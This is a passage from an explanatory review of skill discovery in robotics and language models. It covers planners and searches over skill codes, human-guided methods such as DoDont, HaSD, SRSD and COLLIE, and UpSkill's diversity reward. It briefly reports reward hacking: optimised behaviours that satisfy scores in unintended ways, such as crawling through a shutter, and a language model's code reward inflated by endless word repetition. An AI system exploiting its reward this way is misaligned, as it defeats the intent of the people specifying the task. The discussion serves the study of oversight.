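2. It predicts where each sequence would lead and calculates the reward.
3. It moves its guess towards the better sequences, weighting each by e^(10 × reward), and repeats the process.
4. The robot runs the first code for a fixed number of steps, and the planner starts again from the new state.

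A sequence that scores 0.1 below the best one gets 37% of the best one's weight, and a sequence that scores 1 below gets almost none. When the reward depended on the distance to a goal, the planner looked 10 steps ahead and compared 50 sequences in each of ten rounds. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, the planner looked 100 steps ahead, using four codes for 25 steps each.

Sharma and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated ant, with goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. Without any training on the task, the planner kept the ant closer to its goals than a leading method that plans individual actions, even when that method had been trained on the goal used in the test. Continuous codes worked better than a set of 20 discrete ones.

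A meta-controller trained on the same DADS skills performed about as well as the planner, but needed 200,000 extra steps of practice for each goal. With DIAYN's skills, the meta-controller failed to reach the goals. Sharma and colleagues attribute this failure to the skills' inconsistency, since the same DIAYN code could send the ant along quite different paths. The earlier success with waypoints may be due to the shorter distances, or to running each skill for 100 steps instead of 10.

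They also compared the planner with a policy trained to reach goals within 10 metres along each axis. The two performed about equally well within that range. Beyond it, the policy suddenly got much worse, while the planner declined gradually up to 30 metres.

These tests favoured DADS in one respect, because the researchers had restricted the network's predictions to the ant's horizontal position. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later introduced a version of DADS that needs less practice and tested it on the four-legged robot D'Kitty.

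### Improving on a computed code

Search can help even when a formula provides a code. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the computed code and adjust it using the reward the robot receives. One of their algorithms, LoLA, leaves the network's weights unchanged. It tries several codes near the current one from the same starting state, then moves the current code towards those that score better than the rest.

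Across four behavioural foundation models, searching for a code improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. On Meta Motivo's 45 reward tasks, LoLA improved performance by about 40% in 20 episodes, whereas fine-tuning all of the policy's weights quickly ruined it. The models could therefore already produce better behaviour than they did with the codes given by their formulas. On the simpler robots, LoLA and a second algorithm eventually reached similar scores with different codes, so a task may have more than one good code.

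LoLA has to return the robot to exact earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in the real world.

### Latent Jacobian Steer

In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) search for codes that make a humanoid handle objects, although its controller was trained without any. They use BFM-Zero's controller for the Unitree G1 in simulation, with its weights frozen. The controller turns a code of 256 numbers and the robot's recent measurements into target positions for 29 joints, 50 times a second.

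Since BFM-Zero's reward formula can't take the objects into account, the researchers divide each task into *physical effects*. To get through a sliding shutter, the robot must place its palms beneath the edge, lift the shutter, move its head and torso through, bring the rest of its body clear, and stand up on the far side. Each effect has a score to guide the search and a condition for moving on to the next effect. For example, the lift ends when the edge is at least 0.75 metres high and the arms are pushing it upwards.

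Latent Jacobian Steer (LJS) proposes changes to the robot's joints, then calculates code changes that would approximately produce them. An engineer can easily describe a useful joint change, such as moving a hand slightly to the left, but making it directly can cause the robot to lose its balance. Changing the code preserves the controller's coordination, but it is hard to know which of the code's 256 numbers to change.

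The calculation uses the controller's *Jacobian* J, a table of how much each joint target changes when each number in the code changes slightly. For a wanted joint change Δu, LJS finds the code change Δz that minimises

‖J Δz − Δu‖² + λ² ‖Δz‖².

The first term measures how far the result is from the wanted joint change, and the second penalises large changes to the code. The solution is

Δz = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ + λ² 1)⁻¹ Δu,

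where 1 is the identity matrix. The number λ is the *damping*, so this is a damped inverse of the Jacobian. LJS then rescales the new code to the length that BFM-Zero requires.

If a code change of size 1 moves the joints by s in some direction, LJS achieves a share s² / (s² + λ²) of the wanted movement in that direction. On the shutter task, λ was 0.02 and the median s was 0.048, which gives 85%. If s were 0.005, LJS would achieve 6% of the movement, because achieving all of it would take a code change 17 times as large as the one LJS makes.

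This makes the search more even across directions. If s is 0.2 in one direction and 0.02 in another, random code changes move the joints ten times as far in the first direction as in the second. With LJS the ratio is about two to one, so the search is more likely to try the small adjustments that get a palm under a shutter.

LJS chooses among the joint changes with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws random candidates, tests them, keeps the best and draws the next batch around those. Li and colleagues had used the same method to find their balancing code. For each decision, LJS simulates 1,024 candidates for 0.8 seconds each, starting from the same saved state. The robot runs the best code for 0.4 seconds before LJS searches again, so it follows a sequence of codes rather than one code for the whole task.

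### Within reach but hard to find

Swaminathan and colleagues compared LJS with two searches that directly changed either the 256 numbers or the joint targets. Besides the shutter task, the robot had to climb over a hurdle, and to open a door while carrying a cube. The table gives the number of completed runs out of ten for each task. In the second set of tests, the search could retry failed stages and scored every candidate under four random combinations of friction, mass, motor strength and delay.

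| Task | LJS | Direct code search | Direct joint search | LJS, with retries | Code search, with retries | Joint search, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Shutter | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Door with cube | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 3 | 30 | 22 | 9 |

LJS and the direct code search both send codes to the same frozen controller, so the direct search could have used any sequence of codes that LJS found. The direct search failed ten times on the shutter because it tried the wrong sequences, and with retries it succeeded six times. The search algorithm also mattered, since a direct code search with the weighting rule from DADS's planner got through the shutter in 3 of 10 runs without retries.

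A behaviour that a controller can produce may thus still be hard to find. This matters both to operators who want to produce a behaviour and to those who want to rule it out. If 149 randomly chosen codes are all harmless, 2% of the codes could still be harmful, since a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A more directed search might find a harmful code quickly, and changing codes partway through could produce harmful behaviour that no single code does.

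The comparison might have favoured LJS if the researchers had written effects that suited it. To check, they had the robot carry a 3 kg box through ten points without letting it touch the floor, with no requirements for the robot's hands or posture. LJS completed 12 of 15 runs, compared with 2 for direct code search and 3 for direct joint search. It also did better with a robot hand on four assembly tasks, completing 31 of 40 runs against 21.

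Not every controller can be steered this way. With SONIC, a controller designed to follow supplied movements, the researchers never got the shutter above 0.415 metres. LJS also needs exact positions and contact forces, the ability to return to saved states, and thousands of simulated trials, so it can't run directly on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained a new policy, which used only measurements available on a robot, to imitate a table climb found by LJS. The new policy succeeded in about 96% of simulated trials, but it had to be trained for a single task, which choosing by code is supposed to avoid.

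Another weakness is that people have to write the effects and can leave gaps. In its best run at the shutter, the direct joint search made the robot crawl through on its torso, which satisfied the first four effects. The run failed only because the robot never stood up. If the list had ended with getting the whole body through, the crawl would have counted as a success. Swaminathan and colleagues used a language model to help write the scores, watched the resulting movements and closed the gaps they noticed, which took less than five hours per task.

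### Searching for a whole repertoire

An operator may want several behaviours to choose from instead of just one. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses *quality-diversity optimisation*, which looks for many different behaviours and the best version of each.

The method requires two measurements. A *fitness* score states how good a behaviour is, and a *descriptor* states what kind of behaviour it is. For a two-legged walker, the fitness could be its speed and the descriptor could be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. A grid, called the *archive*, divides the possible descriptors into cells, each of which holds at most one code. The search repeats four steps:

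1. Take some codes from the archive.
2. Change each of them slightly.
3. Run the robot with the new codes and measure fitness and descriptor.
4. Store each new code if its cell is empty or if it beats the code already there.

If a code makes the robot limp with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 70%, it is compared only with codes that produce similar limps. The archive keeps the best of these even if an ordinary walk is twice as fast, because the operator might need that limp if the robot damages its left leg.

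Researchers usually apply this method to a network's weights, where random changes rarely produce coherent movement. Bendib and colleagues instead search the codes of a frozen behavioural foundation model, so they search over 50 numbers rather than about 20,000. Their archive has 2,500 cells, and each search runs 200,000 episodes.

They also use the reward formula to speed up the search. It computes a code z* for the fitness score, and half of the new codes come from moving an existing code 2% of the way towards it:

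z′ = 0.98 z + 0.02 z*.

Small steps improve the codes while keeping them different from one another. Much larger steps would pull the whole archive towards a single behaviour.

Searching codes beat searching network weights on 18 tasks. The advantage was modest for walking and running, but the weight searches scored close to zero in a maze and a task with a cube. A sample of 10,000 random codes also covered more kinds of behaviour than 10,000 random networks. An untrained version of the model did much worse, so the advantage came from what the model had learned, not merely from having fewer numbers to search.

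The researchers also tested the model at different stages of training. In the two tasks they examined, the archive's quality levelled off early, while the codes computed by formula kept improving for much longer. The researchers suggest that the model learns varied behaviours before its formula can select them accurately. This fits the LJS results, where the behaviour was also present before a simple method could find it.

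The archive can contain only behaviours that the frozen model can produce. It also separates behaviours only by the chosen descriptor, so two walks with the same foot contacts compete for one cell, even if the robot waves its arms in one of them.

### Who makes the choice

These methods leave different decisions to people:

| Method | What selects the codes | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
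| Watching skills | A person | A judgement of each skill |
| Meta-controller | Another policy | A reward to train it |
| DADS | An optimiser, while the robot acts | A reward |
| Latent Jacobian Steer | An optimiser, in simulation | Effects and conditions for each stage |
| Quality-diversity | An optimiser fills the archive, and a person or program picks from it | A fitness score and a descriptor |

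Someone who watches 50 skills will probably notice if one of them knocks over a chair, even if they never thought to forbid it. An optimiser can compare far more candidates, but only by score, and the more it compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores well in a way nobody intended. If one candidate in 1,000 does this, the chance of meeting at least one is about 5% in 50 trials and 64% in the 1,024 that LJS simulates for a single decision.

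An archive can combine automatic search with human choice. The optimiser does the tedious searching, and a person picks from a grid whose axes have a known meaning. For example, they could go straight to the cells for a robot that keeps its weight off its left leg, watch what the few codes stored there do, and reject any that do something alarming. Swaminathan and colleagues likewise found video replay the most useful way to tell real progress from a movement that only improves the score.

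## Desirability: using human judgement during training

A person who picks from an archive of skills can reject the alarming ones, but the robot has already practised them by then. On real hardware, that practice can break the robot or something near it, and practising useless skills leaves less time for useful ones. *Guided skill discovery* uses human judgement during training, in the form of constraints, examples or labels that affect which skills the robot learns.

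Skills learned without human guidance include harmful ones because the usual rewards measure only how much the skills differ. A robot that rolls across the floor is as easy to recognise as one that walks, and it can also reach distant states. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) gives the example of a cooking robot that explores what it can do with a kitchen knife and learns to hurt people. Cutting a carrot and cutting a hand both produce detectable changes, so both can earn reward.

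No robot can learn every possible behaviour anyway, and guidance gives people a say in which ones training leaves out.

### Written limits

Some hazards are easy to describe in advance. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, have an engineer define a set of safe states, such as those in which the robot is upright. The engineer also writes a cost that is zero or negative in safe states and positive everywhere else. In their method, URSA, each code is a target for the robot's average behaviour, such as how long each foot spends on the ground. The policy earns as much reward as it can while meeting two conditions:

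- Its average behaviour stays close to the target.
- Its expected total cost, discounted over time, is at most zero.

When a skill is likely to exceed the cost limit, URSA gives more weight to safety and less to the reward and the target. It also never uses an unsafe state as a target for new skills.

A limit on total cost can still allow unsafe steps. If each upright step has a cost of −1 and each fallen step has a cost of 10, 100 upright steps more than offset 5 fallen ones. An engineer can prevent this offsetting by giving every safe state a cost of zero.

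Unusually, URSA learned on a real robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, from five hours of practice. It used a task reward for moving forwards steadily, so it was not fully unsupervised. The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs and searched for the skill that worked best on the damaged robot. URSA beat the alternatives in 3 of 5 real damage tests and 5 of 9 simulated ones, though the real tests covered only two training runs.

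A person still had to bring the robot back when it left the practice area, and some skills barely moved it. The main tests measured variety and recovery from damage, so they give little evidence of how often the safety limit failed. Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning safety limits from data, because an engineer can write down only the hazards they foresee.

### Videos of what to do and what to avoid

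Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, use videos instead of written limits. Their method, DoDont, normally needs four videos of behaviour to encourage and four of behaviour to avoid. A classifier looks at two consecutive moments and estimates the probability p that they come from a good video. DoDont multiplies METRA's reward for movement in the code's direction by this probability:

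r = p(s, s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Suppose a running step and a rolling step each earn a reward of 1 under METRA. If p is 0.9 for running and 0.1 for rolling, multiplying each reward by p makes running earn nine times as much as rolling.

A simulated four-legged robot trained with METRA learned mostly to roll. When trained with DoDont, using four videos of running and four of random movement, it learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed running in only a few. With just one video of each kind, it still learned to run in several directions. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm completed more tasks with DoDont than with METRA.

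The researchers also compared the videos with hand-written rewards. When one side of the floor was off limits, a simple reward of 1 for the safe side and 0 for the other worked very well. Writing a reward was harder when the half-cheetah had to run without flipping. They subtracted a flipping penalty from a running reward, but ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty, and the cheetah did not learn to run properly.

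Multiplying the reward by p worked better than adding p to it, but it has two weaknesses in principle. It can shrink a reward but can't turn it into a penalty, so a robot might still cross a pit to reach good ground on the far side. It could also reward going in circles. Under METRA, a robot that returns to its starting point gets zero total reward. Under DoDont, it could get a positive total by going out over good ground and coming back over bad ground, where the penalty for moving backward is very small.

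The videos also have to come from the robot's own environment, and the running videos showed an agent that could already run. DoDont can turn one such behaviour into many, but someone has to produce the first one.

### Distances measured in words

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to determine which differences between states matter. A fixed program turns the robot's state into a sentence, and the language model rewrites it according to the user's prompt. Another model turns the new description into a vector. The distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is 0 when the descriptions are the same.

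The method works like METRA, except that this distance limits how far φ can move in one step, so a movement that doesn't change the description earns no reward. A user can therefore exclude places or objects by changing the prompt. With one prompt, a simulated ant explored only the northern half of the floor, and other prompts restricted it to the south, east or west. In another example, a robot arm learned to move a banana and a can of meat but not the two inedible objects beside them.

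The researchers also placed an object as far from the arm as possible. The arm learned to move it 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. However, the researchers prompted the language model to describe the gap between the arm and the object until the object moved, and then to describe how far it had moved. This prompt is close to an instruction to reach the object and push it, which the other methods did not have.

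Rho and colleagues also trained a network to convert a description into a code, so that an operator could type where the object should go. Their demonstration used coordinates, so it is weak evidence that the network would work with a request such as "put it near the edge".

The experiments ran in simulation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2024. Someone had to write a careful prompt and the program that described the state. The researchers suggest using models that can interpret images, and these models have improved a great deal since then.

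### Choosing between two clips

People often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't describe precisely. In Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), the method from the paper with the kitchen knife, a person compares two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that fits these choices, on the assumption that

P(person prefers A to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)),

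where R_A and R_B are the total learned rewards in the two clips. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time.

CDP rescales the learned reward to between 0 and 1 and learns skills only in states where that reward is at least β. Hussonnois and colleagues tested this on a half-cheetah with simulated preferences for running backwards. The skills covered only short distances when β was low, and went further but at similar speeds to one another when it was high. Their speeds varied most when β was 0.5.

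The preferences also helped counter the tendency to learn poses. When the discriminator received the full state, the cheetah learned nothing relevant. The researchers then gave the discriminator the last hidden layer of the preference network, which should represent whatever matters to people. The cheetah learned to run backwards at different speeds, much as it did when the researchers chose velocity by hand as the discriminator's input.

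But a robot can reach a preferred place in an unacceptable way. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, describe a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Their later method, HaSD, therefore adds the preference reward r̂ at every step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z + α r̂(s, a).

A larger α makes the skills follow people's preferences more closely but reduces their variety. The researchers also trained a version that receives α as an extra input, so an operator can adjust the balance while using the robot. But this lets the operator switch off the protection, perhaps by mistake, because at α = 0 the agent ignores the preferences and crosses hazardous areas.

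In a round room with four hazardous areas, a second policy learned to reach random goals by choosing among the skills. Its reward did not depend on the hazards. With HaSD's skills, it reached 98.5% of the goals with an average safety cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 for LSD. The preferences thus carried over to this task, although they reduced the safety cost by less than half. A method that maximised the preference reward first and varied the behaviour second had a safety cost of 3.9, but reached only 69% of the goals.

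HaSD also taught five simulated robots to push a box around more of a room than LSD did. But it needs many comparisons. With only 40, it followed the preferences about as poorly as LSD, which uses none.

### Giving behaviours names

Comparing two clips becomes less useful when people want several kinds of behaviour. If someone teaching a robot to play football is looking for good kicks, and neither clip shows a kick, choosing between them provides no information about kicking.

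In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, the same three researchers propose that people label each behaviour instead. A person watches one clip and either assigns it a category, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. The method, SRSD, learns to predict these labels.

The paper's case for naming rests on a short calculation. Let p be the share of clips that are irrelevant, and suppose the rest are divided equally among K categories. A label is informative about some relevant category with probability 1 − p, however many categories there are. A comparison about kicking is informative only if the first clip shows a kick and the second shows something else. The probability of this is

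q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/K.

If half the clips are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time, while a comparison is informative 10.9% of the time with 4 categories and 3.0% with 16.

Every category needs its own examples, so more categories still require more labels. Getting ten informative answers per category would take an average of 80 labels or about 370 comparisons with 4 categories, and 320 labels or about 5,300 comparisons with 16. These figures assume that the computer picks clips at random. Choosing pairs better would also reduce the number of comparisons needed.

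The prediction was tested in a round room where each category was a sector to visit. HaSD's skills began to miss sectors when there were four, whereas SRSD's covered them fairly evenly even with 16.

SRSD reserves part of the code for named behaviours. In the robot experiments, the code has 32 entries. The first 28 are random numbers, and the last four each stand for a named behaviour, with the requested one set to 1 and the others to 0. The policy earns rewards for varied and distinguishable movement, plus a relevance reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the label predictor gives to the requested behaviour. If the code requests running, the relevance reward is −0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and −2.30 when it is 0.1. The relevance reward gets more weight as labels accumulate.

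An operator can request running by setting the named part of the code, then vary the other 28 numbers to get different ways of running. The named part keeps its meaning in a new training run if the engineer uses the same categories in the same order. The other numbers are as hard to interpret as any other code. The number of categories stays fixed throughout training.

### How little of the practice was relevant

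When the computer chose clips at random during SRSD's training, only 15% of the four-legged robot's clips and 2% of the one-legged hopper's received a relevant label. For the hopper, a budget of 1,400 labels gives 28 useful examples to divide among four behaviours.

These labels came from a simulated person, and "relevant" meant resembling one of four benchmark tasks. Some of the other 98% of the hopper's clips might have been useful for another purpose, but someone looking for those four behaviours would have had to watch about 50 clips to find one example.

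SRSD uses *active sampling* to reduce this waste. The label predictor sorts a large batch of clips into categories. SRSD discards the clips labelled irrelevant and shows the person a similar number from each remaining category. With this method, more than half the person's labels were relevant for every robot, and the figure for the walker was 79%. But a clip wrongly sorted as irrelevant never reaches the person, who could therefore miss a useful new behaviour or a dangerous one.

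After further training on benchmark tasks, SRSD was more likely than not to outscore each of the other methods. Its advantage over HaSD was less certain when the researchers used the skills without further training, as an operator choosing by code would. With as few as 40 labels, SRSD still did better than a similar unguided method, but its skills got much worse when more than half the labels were wrong.

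### COLLIE: spreading labels to nearby states

*COLLIE* extends a small number of labels to similar states. A person marks short clips as good, neutral or bad, and every state in a clip gets the clip's label. COLLIE assumes that states a few steps apart are usually about equally desirable. It therefore estimates the desirability of an unlabelled state from the nearest labelled ones in a latent space like METRA's, where the temporal distance between two states limits how far apart they can be in the space.

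For each state s, let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good states. COLLIE gives s the weight

w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)),

which lies between 0 and 2. If the nearest good state is 0.5 away, the nearest neutral one 2 away and the nearest bad one 3 away, the weight is 1.70. If the good and bad distances change places, the weight is 0.30. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this weight, much as DoDont does with its classifier, but it has no separate network to train on the labels. To get labels from varied places, it selects clips whose states are far from those that already have labels.

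The paper proves that this way of classifying states has at most about twice the lowest possible error rate. The proof assumes unlimited independent labels, so it guarantees little with only 40.

In the Ant North test, the safe area was a quarter of the floor, a wedge pointing north from the starting point. *Safe coverage* is the number of safe one-unit squares the ant visits minus the number of unsafe ones, counting each square once. The guided methods used labels from a simulated person, and COLLIE had 40 labels. "Ideal guidance" is a version of COLLIE with a correct weight for every state.

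| Method | Safe coverage | Share of visited squares that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal guidance | 1,381 | 92.6% |
| COLLIE | 1,333 | 96.9% |
| DoDont, adapted | 1,307 | 93.4% |
| DIAYN | −4 | 0% |
| LSD | −1,057 | 18.3% |
| METRA | −1,426 | 20.4% |

DIAYN's score is close to zero because the ant hardly moved. It visited about four squares, all of which counted as unsafe. An ant that explored 1,000 safe squares and 1,000 unsafe ones would also score about zero, so the safe coverage figure means little without the share in the last column.

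The averages imply, very roughly, that METRA's ant visited 2,400 squares, of which 500 were safe, while COLLIE's visited 1,400, nearly all of them safe. Guidance therefore kept the ant mostly out of the unsafe area and also almost tripled the safe floor it learned to reach.

COLLIE's ant still entered about 40 unsafe squares. The metric deducts only a little for this, which is reasonable if the squares are merely out of bounds but not if they are pits.

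The comparison with DoDont is also less favourable to COLLIE than it might appear, because the researchers trained DoDont on clips from the ant's own practice. Their setting did not allow expert videos made in advance. DoDont nearly matched COLLIE on Ant North but did far worse when the ant had to stay inside a circle. On that task DoDont scored −428, COLLIE scored 362 and ideal guidance scored 621.

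COLLIE's average on Ant North fell to 1,036 with 20 labels and 801 with 10, and the results varied greatly between runs. Guidance also can't fix every weakness of the underlying method. When the floor had holes, the ant failed to explore the areas behind them, even with ideal guidance. METRA rewards the ant for travelling as far as possible in the code's direction, so an ant that has gone around a hole has no reason to turn back into the area behind it.

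COLLIE's assumption about nearby states fails in a sudden accident. Suppose a robot breaks a cup in one step, and a person labels the state before it good and the state after it bad, with all neutral states far away. The two states are at most 1 apart in the latent space, so the weight can fall only from 1.46 to 0.54. Movement in the code's direction after the accident therefore still earns about a third of the reward it earned before.

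### The evidence from real people

Most of the labels and preferences in these experiments came from programs. In three small trials, people judged pictures of paths across a floor.

For HaSD, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour and used them to train a reward model, which then supplied the preferences during training. The results were similar to those with simulated preferences, though noisier. For SRSD, the researchers gave 400 labels over 12 sessions totalling about 20 minutes. Each answer took about three seconds in both trials, so naming a behaviour was no faster than making a comparison, but it has the advantage of providing more information.

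The SRSD researchers' labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time. Some of this was chance, but a more important reason was that the simulator rejected paths ending just outside a target sector, while people often accepted them. The simulator is supposed to represent what people want, so when people knowingly accept a near miss, the simulator's rule is too strict and the disagreement isn't a human error. The skills learned from the researchers' labels still looked much like those learned from simulated labels.

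In the COLLIE trial, people followed written task descriptions and gave 40 labels in each of five runs. Safe coverage for the circular area averaged 361, compared with 362 for simulated labels. This is encouraging, but a person can see at a glance whether a path leaves a circle. Judging from video whether a humanoid is carrying a glass safely would take longer and probably cause more disagreement.

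Most of the tests also involved walking or navigating a floor. The exceptions were the kitchen, robot arm and box-pushing tasks, all of which were simulated. URSA used a real robot, but its guidance came from rules written in advance.

### Does guidance bring back the original problem?

Skill discovery was attractive partly because nobody had to specify a task. If people have to provide rules, videos, prompts or labels, they are again specifying what they want, and they can leave something out or get it wrong.

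A reasonable reply is that a few labels can shape a very large number of skills. An ordinary reward function describes one task, whereas COLLIE's 40 labels affected every direction the ant could walk. People also don't have to anticipate every behaviour before training starts, because they can respond to what the robot does. In HaSD's round room, human judgements still reduced harm when a later reward left out the hazards.

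The experiments support only part of this reply. To simulate a person's labels, researchers must write a rule for what counts as good, such as a formula for the northern wedge. An engineer could train the agent with that rule directly, which gave higher safe coverage than the labels did on Ant North and the circular area. The tests show that a few labels can often replace a rule fairly well. But labels would be most valuable where nobody can write the rule, and simulated labels can't test that case.

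Guidance can also remove behaviours that someone will want later. Labelling rolling as a "don't" is sensible for an undamaged robot, but rolling might be the only way a robot with two broken legs can get out of a corridor. Labels that exclude clearly harmful behaviour are therefore easier to justify than labels that exclude everything irrelevant, because the person marking a clip as irrelevant has to guess what future operators will ask for.

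## Skill codes in language models

Skill discovery carries over fairly directly to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the code can be a short prefix such as "Strategy 3" before the question. The prefix stays the same for the whole response, just as a robot keeps one code for a whole episode.

A language model can act on a sentence directly, whereas a robot needs a system like RLZero to turn the sentence into a code. An operator who wants a solution by algebra can ask the model for one, so it is less obvious what a code such as "Strategy 3" would add. Researchers have mainly wanted such codes to make repeated attempts at the same question less alike.

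### Why repeated attempts are alike

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each response has a 30% chance of being correct, pass@5 is 83% for five independent responses. But if the model writes the same response five times, pass@5 is only 30%. The measure is most useful when a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs or code with tests.

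Training on such checks tends to reduce variety. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trace this to the limited number of practice attempts. If a model has two equally good methods and happens to use the first in six of eight attempts, training reinforces the first more. Once the second is rare enough, further training seldom brings it back. Their remedy is to replay varied solutions from the original model, which requires no skill codes.

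### UpSkill's reward

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, train a model to respond differently to each of N prefixes, usually five. For a question x and a code z, each token y in the response earns

r = ln [p(y | x, z, earlier tokens) / p̄(y | x, earlier tokens)],

where p̄ is the average of the token's probability under all N codes. The reward for the response is the sum over its tokens.

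Suppose a response under code 3 begins with "Let", which has a probability of 0.6 under code 3 and 0.1 under each of the other four codes. The average probability is 0.2, so the token's reward is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

UpSkill doesn't need a discriminator like DIAYN's, because the language model can calculate a token's probability under every prefix. Shah and colleagues present the method as an adaptation of Contrastive Successor Features, but its per-token formula is the DADS reward with the next token in place of the next state.

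UpSkill also treats the average reward as an estimate of the mutual information between code and response, but the reward can be much larger. Five equally likely codes can share at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, with a response. If the first word reveals the code, later words add no information about it. But UpSkill's average over codes still gives all five equal weight, so a code that makes the model repeat a word specific to that code can add up to 1.61 to the reward with every repetition. In one run with the Qwen model, the average reward near the end of training was 8.05, five times the maximum for mutual information.

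This may help explain a common failure. Training sometimes collapsed into a different kind of gibberish for each code, and one model often repeated a word or phrase endlessly.

A reward for correct answers is meant to prevent such collapses. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws a question and a code.
2. The model writes several responses with that code.
3. Each response earns 1 if it is correct, plus α times the code reward, minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the original model.
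4. GRPO, a standard training algorithm, makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

After training, the model answers each question once with every code.

### An arithmetic test

In the first experiment, a very small language model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Given 2, 3 and 6, it could write 2 × 3, 6 ÷ 3 or 6 ÷ 2. Pass@1 is the average success rate across the five codes, and pass@5 is the share of problems that at least one code solved.

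| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Correctness and code rewards | 0.390 | 0.897 |
| Correctness reward and drift penalty | 0.908 | 0.940 |

With only the correctness reward, the model settled on one response per problem, so extra attempts did not help. With the code reward, the model favoured different operators under different codes. Under one code it used only division and remainders, which is a poor choice for most problems but the right one for some. Pass@5 rose from 0.793 to 0.897, while pass@1 fell from 0.793 to 0.390.

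The last row, from the paper's appendix, considerably weakens the case for codes. A small penalty for drifting from the original model did better on both measures without any code reward. Adding the code reward to this penalty lowered pass@5 in all four settings tried with the same starting model. With a weaker starting model, it raised pass@5 by about 3 percentage points on average, counting only the best of three reward weights in each setting.

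### Word problems

The researchers next trained three openly available models on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and tested them on 500 others. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The table gives percentages for the runs with the highest pass@5.

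| Model | Pass@1: original | Pass@1: correctness only | Pass@1: with codes | Pass@5: original | Pass@5: correctness only | Pass@5: with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.4 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| Llama | 77.0 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Distilled R1 | 31.2 | 36.2 | 20.4 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.6 |

Qwen clearly benefited. The paper also reports an average pass@5 gain of about 3 points for Llama, but this compares UpSkill with the average of two ordinary training runs. UpSkill's pass@5 is 0.8 points higher than that of the better run, or four questions out of 500, and its pass@1 is 6 points lower. The distilled R1 model got worse on every measure.

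The comparison also leaves out failed runs. The researchers tried four settings of UpSkill on each model and evaluated only those in which both correctness and the code reward rose during training. Three settings met this condition for Qwen, and one each for Llama and R1. The researchers excluded some ordinary runs for similar reasons, but an engineer using UpSkill would have to expect several failed attempts.

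Qwen improved even when trained on the code reward alone, without being told which answers were correct. Its pass@5 rose from 86.0% to 91.2%, and its pass@1 rose from 53.4% to 61.6%. More varied attempts would not by themselves make the average attempt better, so something else must have contributed to the gain in pass@1. The researchers had to stop at a checkpoint before training collapsed.

The benefits did not extend to programming. On HumanEval, a coding test, the best UpSkill version of Qwen tied with the best ordinary version at 82.9%, and Llama's pass@5 fell from 72.6% to 68.3%. Using 10 or 20 codes did not improve pass@k on GSM8K either. Shah and colleagues suggest that many of these problems have only one or two broad solutions, so the extra codes were redundant or unhelpful.

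### What the theory guarantees

Codes can raise pass@k without making the average attempt better. If one code succeeds on a question 50% of the time and another 10%, trying each once gives a 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% chance of at least one success. Two independent attempts at the average success rate of 30% give a 51% chance. Using the two codes therefore lowers the failure rate from 49% to 45%, a relative reduction of about 8%.

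Shah and colleagues prove bounds on this share, G, in terms of the mutual information I between code and response:

1 − exp(−k η² I² / (2φ²)) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp(−k I / (4(1 − u)²)).

Here φ is k ln k / (k − 1), u is the highest success rate of any code, and η measures how strongly a change in the responses affects success. The upper bound means that codes that barely change the responses can't help much. The lower bound guarantees an improvement if two assumptions hold.

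One is that averaging over the codes gives exactly the original model's mix of responses. The drift penalty encourages this, but the main GSM8K runs didn't use the penalty, and training for correctness changes the mix by design.

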